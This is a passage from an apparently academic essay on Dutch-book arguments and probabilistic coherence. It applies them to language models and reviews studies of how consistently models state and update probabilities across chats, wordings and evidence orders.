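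They prove that an agent is safe from deterministic books exactly when each of her credences is an average of those that may come next. This is equivalent to updating by Bayes' rule with *some* view of how the signals relate to the state, even a mistaken one. To be safe from expected losses as well, she must have the right view. (She must also start from a prior, or from a ranked list of priors in which a lower one takes over when the evidence contradicts those above it.)

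If we treat the football agent's draw as a signal, she responds as if 0.7 came up about 58% of the time before a home win and 37.5% of the time before any other result, when the true figure is 50% in both cases. Her credences still average 0.6, so a bookmaker who bets only on the match cannot inflict a deterministic loss, though he can inflict the expected loss in the table.

In Catonini and Lanzani's own example, the credences are deterministic. A startup is either good or bad, and its record of hitting milestones is evidence of which it is. Success makes further success more likely for both kinds of firm, but the startup treats its results as independent. Starting from even odds, its credence that it is good rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, after four successes, when it should be about 0.87. After a success, two failures and another success, its credence is 0.50 when it should be about 0.57.

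An investor can exploit both errors. The firm is worth 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad. After the mixed record, the investor offers to buy it for 0.51. After four successes, the investor offers a cheap loan worth 0.01 to the startup, on condition that the investor gets half the firm if it turns out to be bad. The startup accepts either offer. Averaged over all possible records, it loses about 0.004 if the firm is good and 0.001 if it is bad. Catonini and Lanzani show that such a scheme can work even if the investor's own model of the milestones is somewhat wrong, as long as the startup's beliefs are far enough from that model.

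The startup's credences are coherent, but it is mistaken about how milestones work, so an expected loss can be evidence of a factual error in a coherent agent. A factual error doesn't explain the football agent's expected loss if she knows that her draws are irrelevant, because she can work out from her own Friday credences that trading at the drawn price will lose her 0.10 on average.

### Where the fault lies

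Her Friday credences seem blameless, since she correctly thinks the draw has nothing to do with the match. She could avoid the sure loss by convincing herself that a home win is more likely when she draws 0.7. But she would then have a groundless belief about the draw as well as a noisy credence about the match.

Briggs holds that what matters about a Dutch book is whether it reveals incoherence, and that the books that do are not the same as the books made at a single time. In this case, the answer depends on whether the agent endorses the noise. If she has decided to let a coin move her credence, on Friday she thinks 0.6 is the right credence however the coin lands, yet plans to have a different one. Her opinions conflict in the same way as those of the agent who planned to mark down good news. If the noise just happens to her, she is more like Delia when she expects to get drunk.

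Alternatively, someone whose answers scatter around 0.6 might have a stable credence of 0.6 that she can read only imperfectly. Her mistake is then to price a bet from a single reading. This interpretation is awkward for anyone who identifies credences with betting prices, because when she says 0.50 she would trade at that price. But if she would trade at 0.70 a minute later with no new information, neither price describes her opinion about the match well.

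### Reasons to randomize

Randomness might still be worth having. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) gives the usual Bayesian argument against choosing at random. The expected value of choosing by lottery is an average of the expected values of the options, so it can't exceed that of the best option. Unpredictability can help against an opponent who has to move without seeing the lottery's result, as in rock-paper-scissors, but it doesn't help the football agent, because the bookmaker sees her price before deciding whether to buy or sell.

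Icard argues that randomizing can benefit agents with limited memory, even if they are ideal in every other way. For example, a driver must pass one motorway exit and leave at the next. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. If he always leaves, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never leaves, he misses both. If he decides by tossing a fair coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time.

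A similar limit could make a random credence reasonable. Suppose the football agent can store only 0.5 or 0.7 overnight, although her credence is 0.6. If she always stores 0.5, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 0.60 on Friday and buy it back for 0.50 on Saturday. If she tosses a coin to choose which number to store, he cannot guarantee a profit from bets on the match alone. Her expected squared error for one match is 0.25 either way. But if she tosses a coin for each of a hundred such matches, the stored numbers will add up to about 60, the number of home wins she originally expected, rather than the 50 she would get by always storing 0.5.

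None of this helps an agent who can remember 0.6. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) is also more cautious about random choice in general, and concludes that it is hard to make sense of it without "some difficult consequences".

### Betting on the average

An agent who can make several draws before naming a price can use their average. If the draws are independent, the average of n draws typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.1/√n. Someone who trades against the agent gains 0.10 on average when the price is a single draw, as in the table above. The average gain falls to 0.05 if the agent averages two draws and to about 0.008 if the agent averages a hundred. Averaging also helps Condi. If her two responses to "Florida" are equally likely, their long-run average is 75% for Panama City, which is what conditionalization recommends.

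Averaging removes only the errors that differ from draw to draw. If conditionalization recommends 0.6 and an agent draws 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, her average will settle near 0.5 however many draws she takes, and she will lose money on Lewis's bets.

Averaging over the draws can also create a violation of conditionalization that none of the individual draws contains. Suppose an agent draws one of two equally likely sets of credences about a striker and a match. In the first set, her credence that the striker is fit is 0.8, and her credence in a home win given that he is fit is 0.5. In the second, these numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. Each set is coherent, and she conditionalizes within each. On Friday, her average credence is 0.5 that he is fit and 0.29 that he is fit and the home team wins, so her fair price for a home win given a fit striker is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. On Saturday, the club announces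 that he is fit. Her credence in a home win is now 0.5 in the first set and 0.9 in the second, so her average is 0.70 instead of 0.58.

The bookmaker can buy the conditional bet from her for 0.58 on Friday and sell her the plain bet for 0.70 on Saturday. With the usual side bet, she is certain to lose 0.06, even though she has eliminated the randomness. To avoid this, she must weight each set on Saturday by its Friday credence in the news. The set with the higher credence that the striker would be fit then counts four times as much as the other, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. An agent who makes new draws after the announcement, and has no record of each set's Friday credence, cannot calculate those weights.

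## Whose probabilities a language model states

A language model can give one probability for a home win in the morning and another in the afternoon, with no news in between. The model looks like the agent in the football example, whose Saturday credence could be either 0.5 or 0.7. But we stipulated that agent's credences, and a language model only produces text. Before a bookmaker's profit can show that a model has incoherent credences, we have to say what counts as its credence and what counts as the agent that holds it.

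### Four candidates for a credence

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) gives the example of a text that begins "long explanations of AI are". A model might assign a probability of 0.4 to "dull" and 0.3 each to "fascinating" and "irrelevant". The software around the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy selection. More often it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen.

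A language model asked how likely a home win is may answer "60%" the first time and "50%" the next. This complicates the simplest view, which is that the sampled answer is the model's credence. In favor of that view, the user sees the sampled answer and acts on it, and anyone who bets with the system bets at that price.

One could instead average many answers, which is sensible if they scatter around a stable value. However, the average never appears in any conversation, and a user who asks only once cannot trade at it.

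Using token probabilities requires no sampling. Someone asks the model whether the home team will win, then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 which, according to Goldstein, also counts answers such as "sure" and "no way". But a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 because a home win is the best guess, and still output "60%" when asked for a number.

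The method is also easy to get wrong. Dragonevskiy, who read credences from the first token of each answer, found three faults in the measurements. In one format, a letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. In another case, the first token came from a model's reasoning mode, before the answer began. Answers in a format with numbered options hardly correlated with those in the other formats.

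Other researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability that a sentence is true from the network's internal activity while it processes the sentence. The probe's estimate can differ from what the model outputs. But many probes learn from sentences that people have labelled as true or false. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that these labels bring in outside information, so the estimate is hard to interpret as the model's own belief.

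Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed standards in 2024 for calling an internal representation a belief. Goldstein quotes one of these standards, that the representation should guide action, and doubts that anything inside a language model meets it. A person takes an umbrella because she both expects rain and wants to stay dry, but a language model's output depends only on how probable each token is. Goldstein admits that a network could in principle calculate both beliefs and values in its inner layers and set the token probabilities accordingly. He argues that its outputs would still be too incoherent for many theories of belief.

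Yamin and colleagues apply a similar standard to stated probabilities. They gave models clinical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate chat, they asked for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the relevant information the model had, also knowing the decision would not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, so in tasks like these, their stated probabilities seem to be a fair but incomplete summary of what their decisions depend on.

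A bookmaker can trade only at the prices a system quotes, so whether the system can be exploited depends mostly on the answers sampled from it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense.

### The model, the conversation and the service

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 for a home win in one chat and 0.5 for any other result in a second chat, and neither chat has access to the other. This mismatch is like the disagreement between Christensen and his wife about the rain, in which neither was irrational.

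Goldstein distinguishes "the agent of the model" from "the agent of the context". If the agent is the underlying model, it has given two incompatible answers. If each conversation creates its own agent, which lasts only as long as the conversation, two agents have given one answer each. Goldstein relates the second view to Shanahan and colleagues' suggestion that a model is a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts.

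A company might also use the model to quote prices in a betting app and honour every quote. A customer who opens both chats can sell the company a ticket on each result at these prices, and the company loses 0.10 no matter how many agents there are.

Easwaran and Stern's standard for groups depends partly on whether the members can coordinate. The chats can't coordinate by themselves, but the company can coordinate them, for instance by recording the prices it has quoted. The loss is therefore good evidence of a fault in the service. Whether it is also evidence of incoherent credences depends on whether we count the model as a single agent.

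A service that wants to avoid such losses has to obey what Dragonevskiy calls the law of one price, which requires a proposition to get the same credence in every elicitation context that carries the same information. An elicitation context is the wording, format and preceding conversation in which someone asks a model for a probability. If the app prices a home win at 0.70 in English and 0.50 in Russian, a bookmaker can buy a ticket in Russian and sell it in English. He makes 0.20 on a total stake of 2, or 0.10 per unit. The law allows a lower price in a chat where the user has mentioned that the striker is injured, because that chat carries different information.

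### Does predicting words make a model exploitable?

Goldstein argues that any system that chooses its answers by predicting the next word is bound to be exploitable, however large it is. In his main example, a model answers questions about two incompatible propositions, A (say, a home win) and B (a draw). Three hypotheses about the chances of these results determine the model's token probabilities.

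| | Token probability | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

For a home win, "30%" has a token probability of 0.4 and each of the other two answers has 0.3, so greedy selection produces "30%". For a draw, it produces "40%" in the same way. For "home win or draw", two hypotheses give 30%, so that answer has a token probability of 0.6. The model therefore prices the two separate tickets at 0.30 and 0.40 and the combined ticket at 0.30. A bookmaker who sells the model the separate tickets and buys the combined ticket from it makes 0.40 whatever the result. Goldstein adds that random sampling makes the problem worse, because the model can then give contradictory answers to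 a single question.

A person unsure which hypothesis was correct would use the weighted averages, which are coherent because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. So Goldstein's distribution over answers is enough to set coherent prices. The incoherence comes from quoting the most probable number instead of the average.

Goldstein makes two assumptions about the token probabilities. The first, which he calls semantic coherence, is that the probabilities of answers to different questions all derive from a single distribution over propositions. The second is that the model is uncertain about likelihoods, meaning that it spreads its token probability over several hypotheses and gives each less than half.

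The second assumption does not follow from uncertainty about the match. The 0.4 in the table is the probability that the *words* "30%" come next, and a model can be very unsure who will win yet almost certain which number comes next. If its inner layers work out the weighted averages, it can give nearly all the token probability to "21%", "25%" and "46%" in reply to the three questions. Goldstein considers this possibility but replies that training works against it, because the texts a model learns to predict contain varied opinions about likelihoods and training methods penalize extreme predictions. He allows that such a model may be conceivable, so he identifies a tendency of training and does not prove that every next-word predictor is exploitable.

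There is also evidence that the tendency is weak in at least one model. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each question five times with random sampling switched on. It gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, even though they had asked for four decimal places. If the most likely answer had the same token probability for every question, that probability would be about 0.99. The model's answers were still incoherent, so the spread over answers that Goldstein describes cannot be the main reason for the incoherence.

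Goldstein also discusses giving up semantic coherence. A model could first settle its answers about a home win and a draw, then force its answer about "home win or draw" to fit them. He expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, since people who accept that a home win is likely also tend to accept that a home win or a draw is likely, but he leaves the question to experiment. He accepts that the argument does not apply within a single conversation. A powerful model that has already given 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw has both numbers in its context, and the only coherent continuation is 70%.

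### Two authors, two prices

Dragonevskiy attributes the problem to what training rewards. The argument comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Dragonevskiy gives no institutional affiliation, but the mathematics is short enough to check.

Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts a proposition H, and half from an author who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and informally 20% of the time, while for the second author these figures are reversed. A model learns to predict this text perfectly. If a question about H has a formal style, the probability that the first author is writing is

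(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The model gives an affirmative answer a probability of 0.8 if the question has a formal style and 0.2 if it has an informal one. A bookmaker who sells a ticket on H at 0.80 and buys one at 0.20 makes 0.60, whether or not H is true.

In general, if each author uses a favourite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ. Dragonevskiy gives ρ as the guaranteed profit, which is correct for a stake of 1 on each ticket. The profit per unit of total stake, the measure used in the rest of the preprint, is ρ/2, or 0.30 in the example. A bigger model or more text of the same kind would not reduce the profit, since the model already predicts perfectly.

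Style in the training text is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees with this, and one can object on that basis that the model has made no error. But the user of the deployed model chooses the style freely, and that choice carries no information about H. The model cannot learn this from the text alone, because training never compares its answers to the same question in two styles.

This reply is convincing about the service but less so about the model's credences. The figure of 0.8 is a correct credence that the first author is writing, and it is a bad price for H only because someone sells tickets on H at that price. Dragonevskiy similarly concludes that there is a mismatch between what training rewards and what the user needs, rather than an error in Bayesian reasoning. The theorem also covers only models that learn purely by predicting text. Developers normally train a model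 further before releasing it, and the theorem does not establish how much of the gap remains afterwards.

Dragonevskiy then looked for such gaps in four released models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy had decided to drop the project if the median profit from questions in the same format was below 0.05 per unit staked, and it was below that for all four. Larger profits appeared later, in an unplanned comparison between formats. A bookmaker trading between yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English could make an average of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit, depending on the model.

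The median profit from bets against the largest model was close to zero on questions about capital cities, but 0.43 and 0.48 on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths. The bets in these comparisons were on a statement and its negation or paraphrase, where the highest possible profit is 0.5. One would expect this pattern if the wording mattered most where the model had no firm information. It does not confirm the two-author theorem, since many other mechanisms could also make prices depend on wording, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges.

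### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in larger models by asking questions whose logical connections they knew exactly. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day. For each of these 100 stock-days, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked it for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

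There were four basic ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. They combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session. They then used the linear program to find the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

The average profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021. It was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of them. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. The average was higher for all 14 other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reached 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Because the profit equals the distance to coherence, making that model's 14 answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 0.2 on average. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed tests partly because it had seemed especially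 coherent in early trials, so its low figure is not typical.

Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when questions had closer logical connections. In one comparison, they used eight questions in every set and varied only how the questions were related. In the connected sets, four of the questions split one event into all its possible cases, for example "stock A falls sharply" combined with each of the four things stock B might do at the same time. The other sets spread these four questions over different events. The average profit was about 0.001 higher for the connected sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with one stock over two days.

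They also changed the way they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the original 14 events.

| Change | Effect on the average profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | lower |
| Add a forecasting procedure to follow | much higher |
| Name the company | higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | higher |
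| Ask about all 14 events together | almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | higher for most remarks, up to about ten times |

The remarks came from an imaginary person who wanted the forecast. One remark was that the person had drunk coffee that morning, and another was that a phone battery was at 70%. Both raised the profit significantly. The two remarks with the largest effects were that the person felt "really optimistic about this" and that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

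All 14 questions in a set included the same remark, so the bookmaker was not exploiting differences between prices given with and without it. The remark made the answers less coherent, possibly because it pulled every answer towards the same number. If the answers for an event and for its opposite both move towards 0.7, their sum rises above 1.

A model's incoherence is partly excusable in the case of the gut feeling, but not in the case of the battery. The person reports a gut feeling of 70% about an event in one session and 70% about its opposite in another. A forecaster who gave that opinion a little weight each time would give incoherent prices across the sessions, although each price was a reasonable response to what she had heard. The sessions carry different information, so the law of one price does not strictly apply.

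### Separate chats and single chats

The near-zero profit when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions together suggests that the model can make its answers consistent with one another when it can see them all. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this on three other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with questions about political, economic and other events.

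The study used 30 scenarios of three kinds. Ten paired an event with its negation, to see whether the probabilities added up to 1. Ten described one event in two ways, so the two probabilities should have been the same. Each of the other ten asked about six thresholds in turn, such as whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75% or 80% of Donbass. A higher threshold should never get a higher probability.

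In separate chats, the violation rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a probability of 0.35 that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and 0.88 that it would not. It gave 0.60 to Russian control of at least 70% of Donbass and 0.80 to control of at least 75%. When Filbry and colleagues asked the same questions one after another in a single chat, all three models violated the rules much less often. Gemini did so in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

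The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small, and a series of six thresholds offers many chances for one. Some of their pairs are also not quite equivalent. They treated Elon Musk still being Tesla's Chief Executive Officer as the negation of his being "removed", but he might resign. Similarly, a court can temporarily block a restriction on postal ballots without striking it down. A coherent forecaster could price such pairs in ways that this test counts as violations. These doubts do not affect the Taiwan and Donbass examples, and they would not explain why violations became so much rarer in a single chat with the same wording.

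Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply basic rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across chats. This fits Goldstein's idea of an agent that belongs to a conversation. Goldstein compares such an agent to a person who sticks to an earlier choice even when her present preferences favour another. If a model has just output 0.35 for a blockade, it need only subtract that from 1 to give a coherent probability of no blockade, whatever it would have output in a new chat.

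A model can therefore be coherent within each chat and still give different prices in different chats. If one chat begins by pricing a blockade at 0.35, coherence requires a price of 0.65 for no blockade. If a second chat begins by pricing no blockade at 0.88, coherence requires 0.12 for a blockade. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on a blockade from the second chat for 0.12 and sell it to the first for 0.35, and a service that honoured both prices would lose 0.23.

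### Randomness and context

Very little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence is random. If independent random errors had caused it, averaging five answers to each question would have reduced the typical error by more than half. Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest improvement, because the five answers were usually identical. The model's answers to different questions were stable but inconsistent with each other.

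Putting all the questions into one query almost eliminated the bookmaker's profit, while adding an irrelevant remark could multiply it by about ten. Most of the language model's incoherence therefore depends on context.

Other models may not behave the same way. Andrews and Sarkar asked the other 14 each question only once, so their figures do not separate random errors from stable ones. Filbry and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and report no repeated draws. Some of the disagreement between their separate chats may be random variation that they would also have found by asking an identically worded question twice. The sharp fall in violations within a single chat does not show how much of the disagreement was random, because a model that can see its earlier answers can correct for random differences as well as for differences in wording.

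Averaging cannot remove a stable conflict between the prices a service quotes in two contexts. To remove it, the service has to bring related questions into one context or check each new price against the prices it has already quoted.

### Restarting a model from the same point

Lewis's bookmaker needs to know the agent's updating rule, including how the agent would update on news that never arrives. If the agent is a person, the bookmaker can only ask or guess. Watching one history of forecasts is not enough, as Vovk proved, because the person may have observed something that the record omits.

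Both problems are much easier with a language model. If it has no access to search or other tools, the text it is given is all the evidence it receives, so an unrecorded limp can't explain a surprising price. An experimenter can save a conversation in which the model has priced Friday's bets, then continue one copy with the news that the striker is fit and another with the news that he is not. The two continuations provide both entries in the model's updating rule. If the answers vary, the experimenter can run each continuation a hundred times and count how often each price comes up. A bookmaker who did this before the first bet would have the information that Lewis's argument assumes a bookmaker has.

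Separate copies also avoid a difficulty in experiments with people, where asking about a belief can change what the person does next. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts for this reason. Since an earlier answer seems to influence later ones in the same chat, it is worth testing one copy that is given Friday's prices when the news arrives and another that is given only the information behind them. If only the first copy conditionalizes, the model is keeping to a price on record rather than updating consistently by itself.

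An experimenter who maps a rule like this maps it only for one model and one exact text. The provider may replace the model or change instructions that users cannot see. The model may also give a different price after "the striker is fit" than after "the striker has passed his fitness test". Nobody can test every wording, but the experimenter can test the few pieces of news that matter for a particular series of bets.

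## How language models change their probabilities

To use Lewis's bets against a language model, a bookmaker needs to know the model's current price for H given some piece of news and the price it will set after the news arrives. Experimenters have mostly measured slightly different things, such as whether a model's probabilities drift when nothing has happened, or how far they are from a posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. A bad result on such a test does not always mean that a diachronic Dutch book exists.

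### Drift without news

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced the martingale test for language models. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to the network. The paper imagines a company running a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have reported their results. The company could ask a model how likely the next patient is to recover. It could also have the model generate results for other patients first, add them to the prompt, and then ask about the same patient.

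The model generates the invented results from its own probabilities, so they contain no new information. The probability of this patient's recovery, averaged over many sets of invented results, should therefore equal its starting value. This is the martingale property, and the test applies it correctly because the average uses the model's own probabilities.

In one experiment, the models received 50 random zeros and ones and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 symbols, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from that range were more common over 100 symbols. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and illnesses.

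Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They put less weight on long sequences because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse within 100 steps. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in the study.

Drift of this kind can be coherent. A network that predicts one symbol at a time implicitly gives a probability to every possible sequence, and each of its predictions is a conditional probability derived from these. It can give a one a higher probability at position 100 than at position 51 and still conditionalize perfectly on the symbols so far. The drift is a fault when the positions stand for patients, because the trial is designed so that their order is irrelevant. The same patient then has two prices, depending on whether the company asks about him before or after the invented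 results.

Suppose the model's first price for a ticket on the patient's recovery is 0.60 and its second price is 0.65 on average. The bookmaker buys the ticket from the model at the first price and sells it back at the second. If the second price is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.75, he loses 0.05 half the time and gains 0.15 the other half. His expected profit is 0.05, but this is not a Dutch book, because he can lose. To make the profit certain, he would need the model to accept bets on its own later price as well. Without such bets, he is guaranteed 0.05 on a single patient only if the second price is always exactly 0.65. If he repeats the original trade with 100 unrelated patients, his expected profit is 5, with a standard deviation of 1, so he will almost certainly finish ahead.

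In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one response, so that its earlier answers were part of its input, and they read the probability of each option directly from the network. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

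Putting a few of the model's ordinary answers to the question into the prompt beforehand reduced the drift, as did training the model further so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

They call the early drift "largely transient", but a bookmaker betting against the model could open a new chat each time and trade only on the first five answers. His profit would be expected rather than guaranteed, and he would have it only if the model quoted these probabilities as prices. They are probabilities that a particular letter comes next in a list of answers, and a model may produce a varied list because the instructions ask for one.

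### The order of the evidence

A conditionalizer who learns two facts ends up with the same credence whichever she learns first, but a language model's probabilities often depend on the order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* but argue that it matters less than it seems.

They measure the harm to a model's predictions in log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. They prove that when the order of the evidence is irrelevant, the expected extra loss from reading it in one arbitrary order equals the extra loss of the model's average prediction over all orders plus the loss added by using a single order instead of that average. The added loss is never negative.

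Both parts were small in these tests. After 256 zeros and ones, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.020 bits more per prediction than an ideal Bayesian predictor, and one with 14 billion parameters lost 0.011 bits more. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps probabilities away from zero. On a benchmark of exam questions, the smaller model's probability for the right answer varied with the order of the worked examples in the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

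The order effect comes largely from how a network represents position. It vanished when Chlon and colleagues trained small networks with no information about position. In the 7-billion-parameter model, numbering the positions afresh within each example cut the variance between orders by a factor of about 21 but made predictions slightly worse.

Even when a model's extra log loss is small, the bookmaker's profit may not be, because the loss grows roughly with the square of an error, while the profit grows in proportion to it. Suppose the correct probability after two scouting reports is 0.60, and the model gives 0.55 if it reads them in one order and 0.65 in the other. Its average extra log loss is only about 0.008 bits, less than either Qwen model's. But a bookmaker who opens two chats and supplies the reports in different orders can buy a ticket for 0.55 and sell it for 0.65, for a sure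 profit of 0.10.

That book exploits a difference between two contexts rather than a change over time. A diachronic book requires only one chat, provided the bookmaker controls the order of the reports. Before the model sees them, he sells it a bet on a home win for 0.60, conditional on the two reports having these contents. If they do, he shows them to the model in the order that leads it to 0.55 and buys the bet back at that price. With the usual side bet on the contents, he is certain to make 0.05 times the model's probability that the reports have these contents. If someone else chooses the order at random, he does not know beforehand whether to buy or sell. A model that is Bayesian on average over orders can therefore still be exploited by a bookmaker who chooses the order.

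The order of reports can also be evidence. A fitness report from Friday should count for more than one from Monday, and averaging over the two orders would discard the information about which came later. Chlon and colleagues recommend averaging only when reordering leaves the task unchanged.

### A slope across many questions

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, investigated whether one can predict the direction in which the reasoning will move a model's belief. For a large set of questions, they fitted the line

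change in belief = a + M × prior belief + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a question that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.03 more on average than one that starts at 0.5. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment", because beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low.

Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and reviews of scientific papers. The researchers ran each model under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to argue only for its existing belief. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought combinations of model, question source and condition.

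| Questions | Average slope per reasoning step |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of events | 0.037 |
| Acceptance of scientific papers | 0.086 |
| Opinions from the forum | 0.103 |

The instructions barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with instructions to think critically and 0.075 with no instructions. Oddly, the three negative slopes all came from models instructed to argue only for their existing belief. When copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 slopes for forecasting questions differed reliably from zero.

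A positive slope does not prove that a model violates the martingale property. The property concerns the probabilities an agent assigns to its own future beliefs, whereas the slope depends on how often beliefs actually rose or fell across a set of questions. Those probabilities can differ from the actual frequencies even if the agent conditionalizes perfectly.

Suppose an agent starts out underconfident, with credence 0.6 in propositions of which 80% are true and credence 0.4 in propositions of which 20% are true. It then learns the truth about one proposition in forty. By the agent's own probabilities, a credence of 0.6 has a 60% chance of rising by 0.4 and a 40% chance of falling by 0.6 if the agent learns the truth, so the expected change is zero. In fact, credences of 0.6 rise by 0.005 on average, and credences of 0.4 fall by 0.005. The slope is 0.05, which is higher than the forecasting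 average, but no Dutch book exists against this agent. An agent who conditionalizes but starts out overconfident would have a negative slope.

Timidity is probably not the whole explanation. He and colleagues found that forecasting settings with slopes further from zero also had less accurate final probabilities. This would be unexpected if the model had started too cautiously and then reasoned well.

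Errors in measuring the prior also bias the slope. If a measured prior is too high by accident, the change from it will look too low, which pushes the slope downwards. With true priors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 and independent measurement errors of 0.05, an agent with no predictable changes would get a slope of about −0.06. This random error cannot explain the positive slopes, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment. An agent with a score of zero may therefore still change its probabilities in predictable ways.

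A different problem could push the slope upwards. The beliefs come from a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave a probability for each step, rather than from the reasoning models themselves. The judge was told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the score measures how far the reasoning would move a reader. The published instructions also showed the judge all the steps at once. If seeing the later steps pulled its early probabilities even slightly towards its later ones, the early beliefs would appear to predict the changes. The judge's probabilities correlated well with those of other models and two human evaluators, but this agreement does not rule out such hindsight.

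The models received no new evidence between the prior and the posterior; they only generated more reasoning. An agent that can foresee that more reasoning will raise its credence should raise it now. So the slopes may well be evidence of a fault, though not of a failure to conditionalize on evidence. A bookmaker who knew the fitted line and could trade before and after the reasoning might make an expected profit. The profit would not be guaranteed, because the line describes an average over questions and individual beliefs scatter around it.

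### Posteriors checked against Bayes' rule

Other researchers give a model actual evidence and compare its new probability with a calculated one. This comes much closer to Lewis's argument. Suppose a model gives H a probability of 0.5. It gives the evidence E a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Bayes' rule then requires

P(H given E) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

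If the model reliably gives 0.6 after learning E, the gap is 0.2. The model's probability for E is 0.5, so Lewis's bets guarantee a loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports average gaps of up to 30% between the posteriors that models stated and the correct updates of their priors. Models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task also had this problem. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chacha Chen and colleagues compared stated posteriors in 2026 with the product of each model's own priors and likelihoods (the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true) for four fixed hypotheses. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models are not consistently Bayesian.

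A gap in such a test can come from incoherent initial probabilities or from a faulty update. Suppose that before any evidence arrives, someone asks the model in the example for its probability of H on the supposition that E is true. If it gives 0.6 and then moves to 0.6 when E arrives, its update matches its conditional credence, but its original probabilities were incoherent, and the bookmaker could have exploited them without waiting for E. If it gives 0.8 and then moves to 0.6, the fault is in the update. An experimenter can separate the two cases by asking the conditional question before presenting E, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation.

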